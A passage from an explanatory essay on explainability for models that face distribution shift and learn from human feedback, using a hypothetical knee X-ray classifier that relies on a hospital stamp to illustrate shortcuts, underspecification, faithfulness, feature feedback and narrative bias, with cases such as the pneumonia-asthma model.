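# Explainability for models that meet new environments and learn from people

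## The two settings and the basic terms

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that produces human-readable accounts of what a model's output depends on. The aim is old. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could print the rules behind any diagnosis because its programmers had written them by hand. A modern neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody can simply read the resulting rule off the numbers. Explanation methods try to recover part of that rule after training, or constrain the model during training so that part of the rule stays readable.

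The usefulness of such an explanation may depend on what happens to the model after training. Some models are only used on data similar to their training data. Others are used in new environments or continue to learn from people.

One example can illustrate most of the ideas. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, shortly before a hospital starts using it. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag printed on the film. Writing on knee films is common, and most of the films in the *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) carry a marker for the left or right leg. Radiologists grade the disease on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, from 0 (no sign of it) to 4 (severe), by looking at how far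 the gap between the bones has narrowed, at bone spurs, and at hardening of the bone next to the joint.

Now suppose the training films came from two hospitals, a specialist joint clinic and a general hospital. Only the clinic stamps its initials in the corner of every film, and nearly all the bad knees came from the clinic. A network can then get most of the grades right by examining either the joint or the initials.

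### Closed and open settings

In the closed setting, the developers fix the task and the list of possible answers in advance. They shuffle their labelled examples, hold some back, train the model on the rest, and score it on the ones they held back. *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans* (Lai, Carton and Tan, 2020) describes this random split as a standard assumption of the field. It produces an i.i.d. benchmark, a test whose examples come independently from the same distribution as the training data. The model's parameters don't change after release. Sorting letters by postcode is a nearly pure example of this setting.

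In the open setting, at least one of these conditions no longer holds. The knee classifier might move to a hospital with different scanners and patients, its users might start to want something else from it, or it might keep learning from radiologists' corrections. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of product recommendation, where new products arrive and tastes change daily. He also describes a more difficult case, in which acting on a model's predictions changes the environment it was predicting.

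In practice, the hospital may also have no way to compute a score, because images that arrive after release come without confirmed diagnoses (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019, *Causality matters in medical imaging*).

A system can meet new environments without continued teaching, or the reverse. For example, developers might freeze a classifier and ship it to twenty hospitals, where it gets no further teaching. Radiologists might instead correct a classifier every day at the clinic where it was developed, so the teaching continues in an environment that hardly changes.

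### What can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Here, x is a film, y is its correct grade, p is the training distribution and q is the distribution in use. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions in these terms.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relationship between input and answer does not: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). Medical imaging has several versions of it. An acquisition shift is a change of scanner or imaging protocol. *RadEdit* (2023) counts image markings among the things such a shift alters, and the clinic's stamp is one of these markings. A population shift is a change in the patients, who may be older, for instance. If the anatomy determines the grade, every film at the new hospital has the same right answer it would have had at the old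 one. A model that relies on the joint therefore has a fair chance of coping, but one that relies on the stamp in the corner no longer has the evidence it used.

Concept shift is the opposite case, where q(x) = p(x) but q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). The films look the same, but the correct answer has changed. This happens easily with grades, because a grade depends on a convention. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) had to merge the two lowest Kellgren-Lawrence grades because of how the data had been collected, so the same knee can have one number in their data and another in a hospital's records.

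(There is also prior probability shift, where the mix of answers changes but the films within each grade look as before: q(y) ≠ p(y), with q(x | y) = p(x | y). Move the classifier from the joint clinic to a routine screening programme, where most knees are healthy, and this is roughly what happens.)

The user's goal can also change while the scanner, patients and grading conventions stay the same. This resembles concept shift because each film now has a new answer, but the only change is in what somebody wants to know. Knee research has many such goals. The review *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* counted nine definitions of "progression" across 33 studies; some concerned joint structure, some symptoms, and some whether the patient later had surgery. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network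 trained to predict the patient's reported pain instead of the radiologist's grade. A model built for one of these goals can look suitable for another, and nobody can tell from the films that it isn't.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature, such as the stamp, that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this idea precise by defining the relevant input features as the ones the task is meant to be solved with. Any correlation between the answer and another feature is spurious, even if the correlation is perfect.

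Some of these correlations exist in the world, and others come from how the data was collected. Arthritis is more common in older people, so signs of age elsewhere in the bone will correlate with high grades in any representative sample. The stamp correlates with arthritis only because of which hospitals supplied the films. Better sampling would stop the stamp from predicting arthritis, but the signs of age would remain just as predictive.

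Relevance depends on the task. An archivist sorting films by hospital needs the stamp, not the joint. So a change of goal can turn a shortcut into the proper evidence, or the reverse.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the word to the decision rule instead of the feature, and they order rules by how far each one carries. Take four rules for the knee films:

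- Answer "arthritis" whenever the film contains a white pixel. This fails on the training films already.
- Memorise every training film. This succeeds in training and fails on the films the developers held back.
- Look for the stamp. This does well on the training films and on the held-back films, and fails at a hospital that stamps nothing.
- Look at the joint. This works in all three places.

The third and fourth rules give different predictions only at the unstamped hospital, which an i.i.d. benchmark does not include. This is called underspecification, where several rules fit the training and test data but give different predictions on other data.

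"Relies on the tag" can also be defined precisely. Adebayo and colleagues take films that have no tag and that the model does not place in the class associated with the tag. They paste the tag into these films and call the fraction that switches to that class the spurious score. The score is easy to compute, but only if one already suspects the tag.

### How people teach models

The simplest teaching signal is a label, such as the 3 that the radiologist enters after looking at a film. Preferences are comparisons, as when she picks the better of two draft readings of the same film or ranks several. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats rankings and pairwise choices as the best-known form of comparative feedback. Developers commonly fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices and then train the first model to produce outputs that the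 reward model scores highly. This is one of the main methods of post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers shape a language model's behaviour.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes demonstrations from corrections. A demonstration is a complete example of how to do the task, given without reference to anything the learner has done. For example, the radiologist reads a film from scratch while the system records her steps. A correction amends the learner's own attempt and indicates only that the amended version is better than the original, so the amended reading may still be poor. People can also comment in ordinary sentences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how a system may convert these comments into rewards or use a language model to interpret them.

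A label or ranking alone doesn't show why an answer is right. Suppose the classifier correctly grades a stamped film as a 3, and the radiologist confirms the grade. Her confirmation supports the stamp rule and the joint rule equally.

Letting people correct a model's reasons is meant to fill that gap. The model's output comes with an account of what it depended on, here the corner of the film, and the radiologist strikes out the corner but leaves the grade alone. This kind of training is called explanatory interactive learning. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) traces it back to EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows the words behind each decision and lets the user turn their weights up or down. With labels alone, a user can tell the sorter that a colleague's message about baseball is personal and not work, but not which words should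 have mattered. The method assumes that the displayed reason is the one that drove the output; otherwise the user is correcting something the model never did.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. Many methods compute it from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. On a knee film, the bright area might lie over the gap between the bones or over the stamp. The map shows little beyond location, so a bright patch at the edge of the joint doesn't show whether the narrowing or a bone spur made the difference.

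Concept explanations use properties that people have names for. One approach takes a finished model and measures how strongly its output depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "bone spur". Koh and colleagues instead build the concepts into the model. The first part of their concept bottleneck model, g, turns the film x into ten clinical values (joint space narrowing, bone spurs, calcification and so on), and the second part, f, computes the grade from those values alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The stamp is not one of the ten values, but it can still distort the grade, because g may have learned to predict a narrow joint wherever there is a stamp. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a skewed validation set would hide this.

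Another approach ranks the training examples by their influence on a particular prediction. If the films that most influenced a grade of 3 all bear the clinic's stamp, but their joints look nothing alike, the engineer has reason to worry that the model is relying on the stamp. The ranking doesn't identify what the films have in common, so she has to notice the stamp herself.

A counterfactual explanation shows which change to the input would have changed the output. For example, one can paint out the stamp, run the film through the model again, and see whether the grade drops. *RoentMod* similarly uses a generative model to add a disease to a clear chest X-ray and compares the predictions before and after. With the bottleneck model, one can also reset a predicted concept, such as joint space, to normal and see how the grade changes. This shows how the model computes its grade, but not what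 would happen to a patient whose joint really widened.

Some models produce explanations in words. *Application Of Vision-Language Models For Assessing Osteoarthritis Disease Severity* (2024) pairs knee X-rays with captions that describe findings such as mild narrowing on the inner side of the joint, and a model can produce such a sentence alongside its severity grade. But the sentence is another output, and it may come from a different process than the grade did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the further problem that asking a language model to explain a decision may change that decision.

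Finally, researchers can examine a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while turning a film into a grade. *SHORTKIT-ML* searches for shortcuts in the internal representations of medical imaging models. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. If a probe can predict the hospital, the network has encoded information about the hospital. Testing whether the grade depends on that information requires an intervention.

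Most of these methods explain one prediction at a time. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example with a short set of rules that approximates it everywhere. When a model is about to be moved to a different hospital, a global explanation is closer to what is needed, but it is harder to produce.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the classifier does rely on the stamp, and two tools each produce a heat map for the same film. The first map is bright over the joint, and the second is bright over the corner, where the stamp is. The second map is correct, but a radiologist choosing between them will probably prefer the first because it matches how she reads films herself, and she may well conclude that the second tool is broken.

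Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement of an explanation can measure only plausibility, because someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

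Better human performance does not establish faithfulness either. They illustrate this with an invented text classifier, paired with a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights contain nothing about how the classifier works. That might be good enough for a frozen model on familiar data. At a new hospital, the link between sensible highlights and correct answers could break without anyone noticing, because nothing ties the highlights to the classifier's computation.

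Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. A method may be faithful enough for one task or one region of the inputs but not for another. Researchers cannot directly observe a model's reasoning to compare it with an explanation, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validity of these tests as an open problem.

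### The two questions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a system needs no explanation if its errors matter little or long use has shown it to be sound, as with postcode sorting. They think explanations are needed when the problem statement is incomplete, so that developers cannot write down everything they want and test for it. Moving a model to an unfamiliar hospital seems to be such a case. Lipton attributes the demand for interpretability to the mismatch between test scores and the real consequences of deployment, and Lai and colleagues suggest that people may be better placed to correct a model's errors when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. These are arguments and conjectures, so it remains to be shown whether the open setting makes explanations more valuable, beyond what broader testing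 would provide. If it does, a second question is how people should test an explanation that has to hold for future cases, such as films nobody has seen yet, and for a model that will have changed by then.

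## Why a test score says less when environments change and people teach

### What the score guarantees

A test score is a strong guarantee within its limits. Suppose the developers of the knee classifier hold back 10,000 films at random, and the classifier gets 90% of them right. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a score on n independent test cases differs from the classifier's true accuracy by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). When n is 10,000 and this bound is 5%, t is 0.0136, so the developers can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the score. The bound doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds even if nobody understands the network.

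The margin holds only if the films are independent draws and the developers haven't used them to train the classifier or to choose it from among others. (If they score 50 candidates on the same films and want all 50 margins to hold together, the margin widens to about 2 points.) "True accuracy" means average accuracy on the distribution that supplied the films. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this kind of validation as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. A classifier can meet that contract and still fail on every patient in some small group, or fail at the next hospital. Testing on four times as many films would halve the margin, but the test would still measure only average accuracy on the original distribution.

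### When the benchmark prefers the stamp

Suppose the signs of arthritis in the joint match the correct label on 90% of films at any hospital, and the clinic's stamp matches it on 95% of the training films. The classifier then moves to a hospital that stamps only the films from one of its two X-ray rooms. Patients go to whichever room is free, so the stamp there matches the label half the time.

On the i.i.d. benchmark, a classifier that relies on the stamp scores about 95%, and one that relies on the joint scores about 90%. The gap is much wider than the margin of error, and the stamp classifier does perform better on films from the original hospitals, so the developers release it. At the new hospital its accuracy drops to 50%, no better than chance, while the joint classifier would still have been 90% accurate.

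Using both clues doesn't help. Suppose half the training films show arthritis and the two clues go wrong independently. They then disagree on 14% of the films, and the stamp is right in about two thirds of those. The most accurate rule follows the stamp whenever the clues disagree, so it gives the same answers as reading the stamp alone. More films from the same hospitals would only make this outcome more certain.

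D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because a model that relies on the right evidence cannot get the best score. They distinguish it from underspecification, where several models score about equally well. If the stamp's match in the training data were lowered to 90%, both rules would score 90% on the benchmark. Something arbitrary, such as the random numbers the network started from, would then determine which rule it learned.

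This distinction affects whether developers can catch the problem by retraining the classifier, say, ten times. If the failure is structural, all ten copies will probably rely on the stamp and fail together. If the problem is underspecified, some copies may rely on the stamp and others on the joint, and their predictions will then differ visibly on the new hospital's films.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a simple model of an epidemic. In it, β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine that difference but not β and D separately. Growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.25 with D = 20. With the first pair, the model predicts that about 1.5%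 of the population will be infected at the peak, compared with 48% with the second. More early case counts would not settle which pair is right, so epidemiologists use other information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

### How much equally good models can differ

To look for the same thing in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Not every change to the photographs had this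 effect. Altering the brightness produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

They also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings. The spread in accuracy there was only about twice the usual one, but two copies typically gave different answers on 51% of the photographs. On the ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object, they differed on about 25%. (Some of this simply follows from low accuracy. The copies got about a quarter of ObjectNet right, and there are many ways to be wrong.)

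The medical results are similar but more mixed. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test, and the smaller number of those images doesn't fully explain the difference. For a skin-condition classifier tested across skin types, much of the extra variation could have been sampling noise.

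Another of their experiments measured reliance on a shortcut directly. They made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, by varying the random seeds, and trained each to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They then tested the versions on sentences about people in various occupations, and measured how strongly each version's tendency to link "she" to an occupation correlated with the actual share of women in it. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A buyer comparing test scores could not have known that some versions relied on the stereotype about twice as much as others.

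The numbers are specific to ResNet-50 and BERT, which are long out of date. The argument still applies to newer models, because a random split draws the test data from the same distribution as the training data.

### Explanation or more validation?

None of this yet shows that anyone needs explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people do need them, and their argument depends on distinguishing uncertainty from incompleteness. Their example of uncertainty is the estimated position of a missile, which may be wrong, but by an amount engineers can calculate. The 1.4-point margin is also a quantified uncertainty. An incomplete problem statement, by contrast, leads to an error that nobody has quantified. One of their examples is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. They regard explanations as one way, though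 not necessarily the only way, to make the effects of such gaps visible.

Lipton reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what goes into a score. Computing one takes only predictions and correct labels, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something else. They might want to know whether a model relies on something people can manipulate, as in his discussion of credit ratings. Applicants can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them more able to repay. The debt ratio may therefore predict repayment well in old records and much less well once applicants know that it counts. A lender who can see that a model relies on the ratio can anticipate this problem, but can't detect it by testing the model on the old records, because the people in them hadn't started manipulating their ratios yet.

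Lipton also argues that if trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, then showing its accuracy should be enough, and interpretability adds nothing. Several writers on medical AI start from roughly this idea. London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, describes the view they oppose, that a system must be able to justify its recommendations by the causal relationships and principles of its domain. He would put accuracy first. Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability*, and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, also prefer validation to explanation.

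The argument for validation is that a hospital wants correct diagnoses and can count them. Insisting on a readable model may reduce accuracy, and in a screening programme of 100,000 people, a drop of two percentage points means 2,000 more wrong results. Medicine has also long used unexplained treatments, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it acts.

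Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this approach reliabilism and compares it with explaining opaque models and with building readable ones. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it hinders generalisation or good joint decisions by clinicians and machines. A review of the dispute, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

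In the knee example, validation works very well if the developers have labelled films from the new hospital, and they need only 47. With a pass mark of 70%, a classifier with 50% accuracy has less than a 2.5% chance of passing, and one with 90% accuracy has less than a 2.5% chance of failing. A radiologist could label that many films in an afternoon, and the test would work even if nobody knew about the stamp.

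Testing the model is harder when the films don't exist yet because the hospital is still choosing its scanner, or when the confirmed diagnoses will take months to arrive. Rare patients are also a problem, because the developers would have to go through about 4,700 films to find 47 from a group that makes up 1% of patients. A good result applies only to the hospital as it was when the sample was taken.

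Stress tests avoid part of this problem, because developers can often build them from the films they have. D'Amour and colleagues describe several kinds, including two that don't involve an explanation. One is to change an input and see whether the output changes, as the spurious score does with a pasted tag. Another is to score subgroups separately. If every film from the clinic carries a stamp, a model that relies on the stamp will diagnose arthritis in all of the clinic's patients, including the healthy ones. A separate score for the healthy clinic patients exposes this error.

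But somebody has to think of the stamp, or at least of splitting the films in the right way. An explanation can suggest which stress test to run, and the test can then confirm or refute the suspicion. This is a smaller role than advocates of explanations sometimes claim for them. Only experiments can show how often today's methods point to a shortcut that nobody already suspects.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is not enough to predict performance somewhere else. An engineer who learns that the classifier reads the stamp can't predict its accuracy at the new hospital until she also learns that the hospital stamps films by room. Karimi (2026) argues more generally in *Position* that, without causal assumptions, explanations may be unreliable outside the context they came from. He offers a proof that the true causal model of a system is both necessary and sufficient for accurate and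 complete answers to the questions people ask of explanations. However, he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, so much of the result follows from the definition. Nobody has the true causal model of knee X-rays across all hospitals, but the engineer needs much less, only some idea of which relationships will still hold after the move. A radiologist knows that ink on a film has nothing to do with cartilage, and the practical problem is how to get that knowledge into the model.

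### What labels cannot teach

If the stamp and the signs in the joint agree on every training film, the radiologist's labels can't distinguish a rule based on the stamp from one based on the signs, however many films she labels. Both rules assign the same probability to every label, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors. She can rule out the stamp rule with a single statement that the stamp is irrelevant.

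Perfect agreement is an extreme case. If the two clues agree on 99% of films, a learner needs 299 random films for a 95% chance of seeing one where they differ. At 99.9% agreement, it needs about 3,000. Labels therefore work eventually, and a direct statement saves more of them the more often the clues agree. The radiologist could also blank out the stamp on one film of an arthritic knee and label the result. That single label would teach the learner as much as the statement, but she would only think to make such a film if she suspected the stamp.

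Theorists call statements of this kind feature feedback. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) traces the formal version to a 2018 paper by Dasgupta and colleagues. The teacher corrects a wrong label and also names a feature that distinguishes the new example from an earlier one, such as a bone spur present in one knee and absent in the other. In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020), Dasgupta and Sabato gave algorithms that tolerate a teacher who is sometimes wrong. They proved limits on the number of mistakes the learner makes that do not depend on the number of features. The algorithms need certain facts about the problem as inputs, although a wrapper can search for suitable values.

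How much it helps to have a mistake limit that doesn't depend on the number of features, even for X-rays with millions of pixels, depends on the rule. Suppose one feature out of a million decides the answer. A learner that gets only labels can start with a list of every one-feature rule, predict with the majority, and remove the rules that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. If the rule instead requires ten features at once, the limit is nearly 180. Feature feedback therefore helps more as the rules get more complicated. It also helps when two features always match in training, because a label-only learner can make few mistakes there and still end up with both rules on its list.

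All this relies on the teacher being mostly right about what matters. A radiologist might tell the model to ignore a faint bone texture because she never learned to use it, even though it predicts arthritis at every hospital. Her correction would make the model worse everywhere.

A more general approach lets people restrict the explanation itself. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023), Pukdee and colleagues write g(h, x) for the explanation of model h on input x, and C(x) for the set of explanations a person would accept. The model satisfies the constraint on x if g(h, x) belongs to C(x). For the knee classifier, g could be the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels in the corner, and C(x) could allow only values close to zero. Small changes to the stamp must then have almost no effect on the grade.

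Nobody can check whether a model meets the constraints on every possible film, so one checks a random sample and allows some slack. The theory concerns when a model that meets the constraints on the sample will probably also come close to meeting them on average. Pukdee and colleagues call this property EPAC learnability, for "explanation probably approximately correct".

A textbook bound shows why constraints can reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite list of N rules, one of which is perfect, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. To be 95% sure of an error rate below 5%, it needs about (ln N + 3)/0.05 examples. That is 338 examples for a list of about a million rules, and 199 if a constraint cuts the list to about a thousand. The constraint must leave a good rule on the list, and it helps less if it removes few of the rules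 that would have fitted the examples anyway.

This theory's argument from sample to average works only for films from the same distribution as the sample, as is also true of a test score. If the developers check the constraint on the clinic's films, they have no guarantee about the gradients on films from another scanner. Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes, so a network can be insensitive to slight smudging of the stamp and still change its grade when the stamp is gone. Training methods that penalise wrong reasons have both problems.

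### When the learner picks the questions

So far the radiologist has been free to comment on whatever she likes. In active learning, the model selects the examples she sees, usually those whose predictions are least certain, because labels are expensive and uncertain cases tend to be informative. Explanatory active learning is explanatory interactive learning with examples chosen this way. Over many rounds, she sees the model's answers and reasons improve, and she forms an opinion of it.

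Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, point out that this opinion may be too favourable. A machine that asks about the points it is least sure of won't be led to the mistakes it makes with high confidence. They show this with an artificial data set of 941 blue points and 100 red ones. The red points sit in 25 small clusters on a five-by-five grid, with the blue points between them. A classifier trained on about ten points finds a few of the red clusters and labels everything else blue with high confidence. It then asks about points around the clusters it has found, where it soon performs well. The user sees good predictions with sensible reasons and has no occasion to notice the other clusters.

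They call this narrative bias. A companion paper by the same authors, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020), gives it a formula. If L_t(x_t) is the model's loss on the example it asked about in round t, and R_T is its true average loss after the last of T rounds, then

narrative bias = (1/T) Σ L_t(x_t) − R_T.

A negative value means the model seemed better to the user than it is. If the model was wrong on 5% of its questions and is wrong on 30% of all cases, the bias is −25 percentage points.

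A random held-out test set would reveal the classifier's true average accuracy, but that average can hide poor performance on one class. Suppose the classifier knows five of the 25 red clusters and calls the rest blue. It misses about 80 points out of 1,041, so it is still right 92% of the time, but it misses four fifths of the red class, which would make it a terrible classifier if red stood for disease.

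As a remedy, Popordanoska and colleagues propose letting the person choose the examples, guided by a summary of the whole model, which might consist of 5 to 30 simple rules. One rule their program extracted from hepatitis records predicts death for patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 whose alkaline phosphatase level is above 73. A doctor can judge such a rule quickly and supply the record of a patient who contradicts it. They argue that showing the rules would not be enough if the machine still chose the examples, because its questions would still miss the mistakes it makes with confidence.

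They also prove a limit on this kind of teaching. Let ρ be the largest possible error between a model and its summary. Even an ideal teacher, who corrects the model until its summary matches the summary of the correct model, can only guarantee that the model's error is at most 2ρ, because the learned model and the correct model can each differ from that shared summary by up to ρ. With summaries that are up to 5% off, the final model could be wrong on 10% of cases while its rules look perfect. The "users" in both papers' experiments were programs that searched for misclassified points, so the results show what an attentive teacher could gain from a summary, but not that doctors would behave that way.

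### A good summary can fail after a shift

The error ρ is an average over some distribution of inputs, which raises the question of what happens to a summary when the distribution changes. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, has a theorem about this. It compares a true model, f_W, with the model one gets by using an explanation to make predictions, f_E. It makes three assumptions:

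- The loss on any input lies between 0 and some maximum B.
- On the training distribution P, the average losses of the two models differ by at most ε₀.
- There is a region A of the inputs where f_E does worse than f_W by at least δ on average.

Suppose the data shift towards the region, so that a share λ of the new distribution comes from A and the remaining 1 − λ from the old mix. The average loss of f_E on the new distribution then exceeds that of f_W by at least λδ − ε₀, because the part from A contributes at least λδ to the difference and the part from the old mix can reduce it by at most ε₀.

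As a numerical example, let f_W be the knee classifier and f_E a short list of rules that summarises it. Count a loss of 1 whenever a model's output differs from the classifier's. The classifier then has no loss, and the rule list's loss is the share of films on which it misdescribes the classifier. Suppose 2% of the training films show a metal implant, and the rule list is wrong on half of those and right on all the others. It then matches the classifier on 99% of the training films, so most people would call it an excellent summary. Here ε₀ is 0.01 and δ is 0.5.

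The classifier moves to a surgical centre where a fifth of the films come from implant patients and the rest follow the old mix, so λ is 0.2. By the theorem, the rule list's error is at least 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.09, or 9%. The exact error is 10.8%, because the old mix also contains a few implants. The explanation's accuracy has fallen from 99% to about 89%, though neither the classifier nor the rules have changed.

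Li takes f_W to be the true relationship between features and outcomes and uses "faithful" to mean close to that relationship, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use it to mean close to what the model computes. Li adds that the shift leaves the true model unchanged, but the theorem only limits the change in its average loss to λB, which would allow a change of 20 points in this example. How modest the shift is also depends on the numbers, and raising the rule list's guaranteed error to 20% would require a λ of 0.42. The new distribution only reweights inputs that already occur in training, so the theorem doesn't cover films unlike those in the training data.

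The proof works for any two predictors, whether or not one came from an explanation, so it applies to the stamp reader and the joint reader. If A is the set of training films on which the stamp is wrong, raising A's share until the stamp is right only half the time takes a λ of about 0.47. The theorem then guarantees that the stamp reader will do at least 38 points worse than the joint reader. The actual gap is 40 points, with scores of 50 and 90 as before. A fidelity figure computed on the training distribution is an i.i.d. benchmark, so it has the same weakness as other i.i.d. benchmarks.

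Li proposes collecting many explanations that are both faithful and useful for prediction, and combining them. His proof that such explanations exist assumes that a badly unfaithful explanation cannot produce a nearly optimal model by accident. The clinic's stamp breaks that assumption, because identifying arthritis by the initials in the corner is badly unfaithful to the disease but right 95% of the time on the training distribution.

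## Shortcuts and wrong lessons found in working systems

Researchers have described many models that scored well while relying on the wrong evidence. They often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was picking up subtle facial expressions from the person asking the question, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

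Case reports can show that the problem occurs in real systems and that an explanation helped someone find it at least once, but not how often explanations fail to reveal it. The published record would look the same if explanations had exposed 20 shortcuts out of 25 or 20 out of 2,000, because unnoticed shortcuts don't get reported. To estimate the miss rate, researchers have to plant the shortcuts themselves so that they know the total.

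### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of the patient's characteristics. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5.)

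The project also tried a less accurate program that wrote out its predictions as rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home, where their risk would have been much higher.

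The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, though they couldn't confirm this by examining them. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For instance, the networks might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

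Nobody used the networks on patients, so there is no outside result to report. Data from other hospitals might not have revealed the problem. If those hospitals also send asthmatics to intensive care, their records contain the same pattern, and a network that relies on it would score well there too. The harm would have started only when doctors acted on the predictions and changed who got intensive care.

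Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on the goal. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers, although it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. Insurers want to know what happens to patients who get the usual care, and asthmatics do well under that care.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model meant to be both accurate and readable:

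log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the probability of death, each f_j is a curve for one of 46 characteristics, and the f_ij are ten terms for pairs of characteristics. A doctor can look at a plot of each of the 56 terms and delete or redraw any of them. On held-out patients the model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.849 of the best opaque method tested, so making the model readable did not worsen its predictions here.

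The asthma pattern turned up again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the researchers in the 1990s hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but say that this needs investigation. If they are right, the original researchers caught one of at least three such patterns, and did so because they happened to be testing a readable program alongside the networks. The plots also showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for a rate that was normal or hadn't been measured.

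Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the model's score on the held-out patients, because the pattern holds for them too. A developer who judged the model only by this score would put the term back.

### A tag in the corner of the photograph

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a wrong lesson that came from an accident of data collection, much like the clinic's stamp, whereas the one in the asthma case was a real fact about hospitals. The study examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both had excellent test accuracy for the time on categories such as horses.

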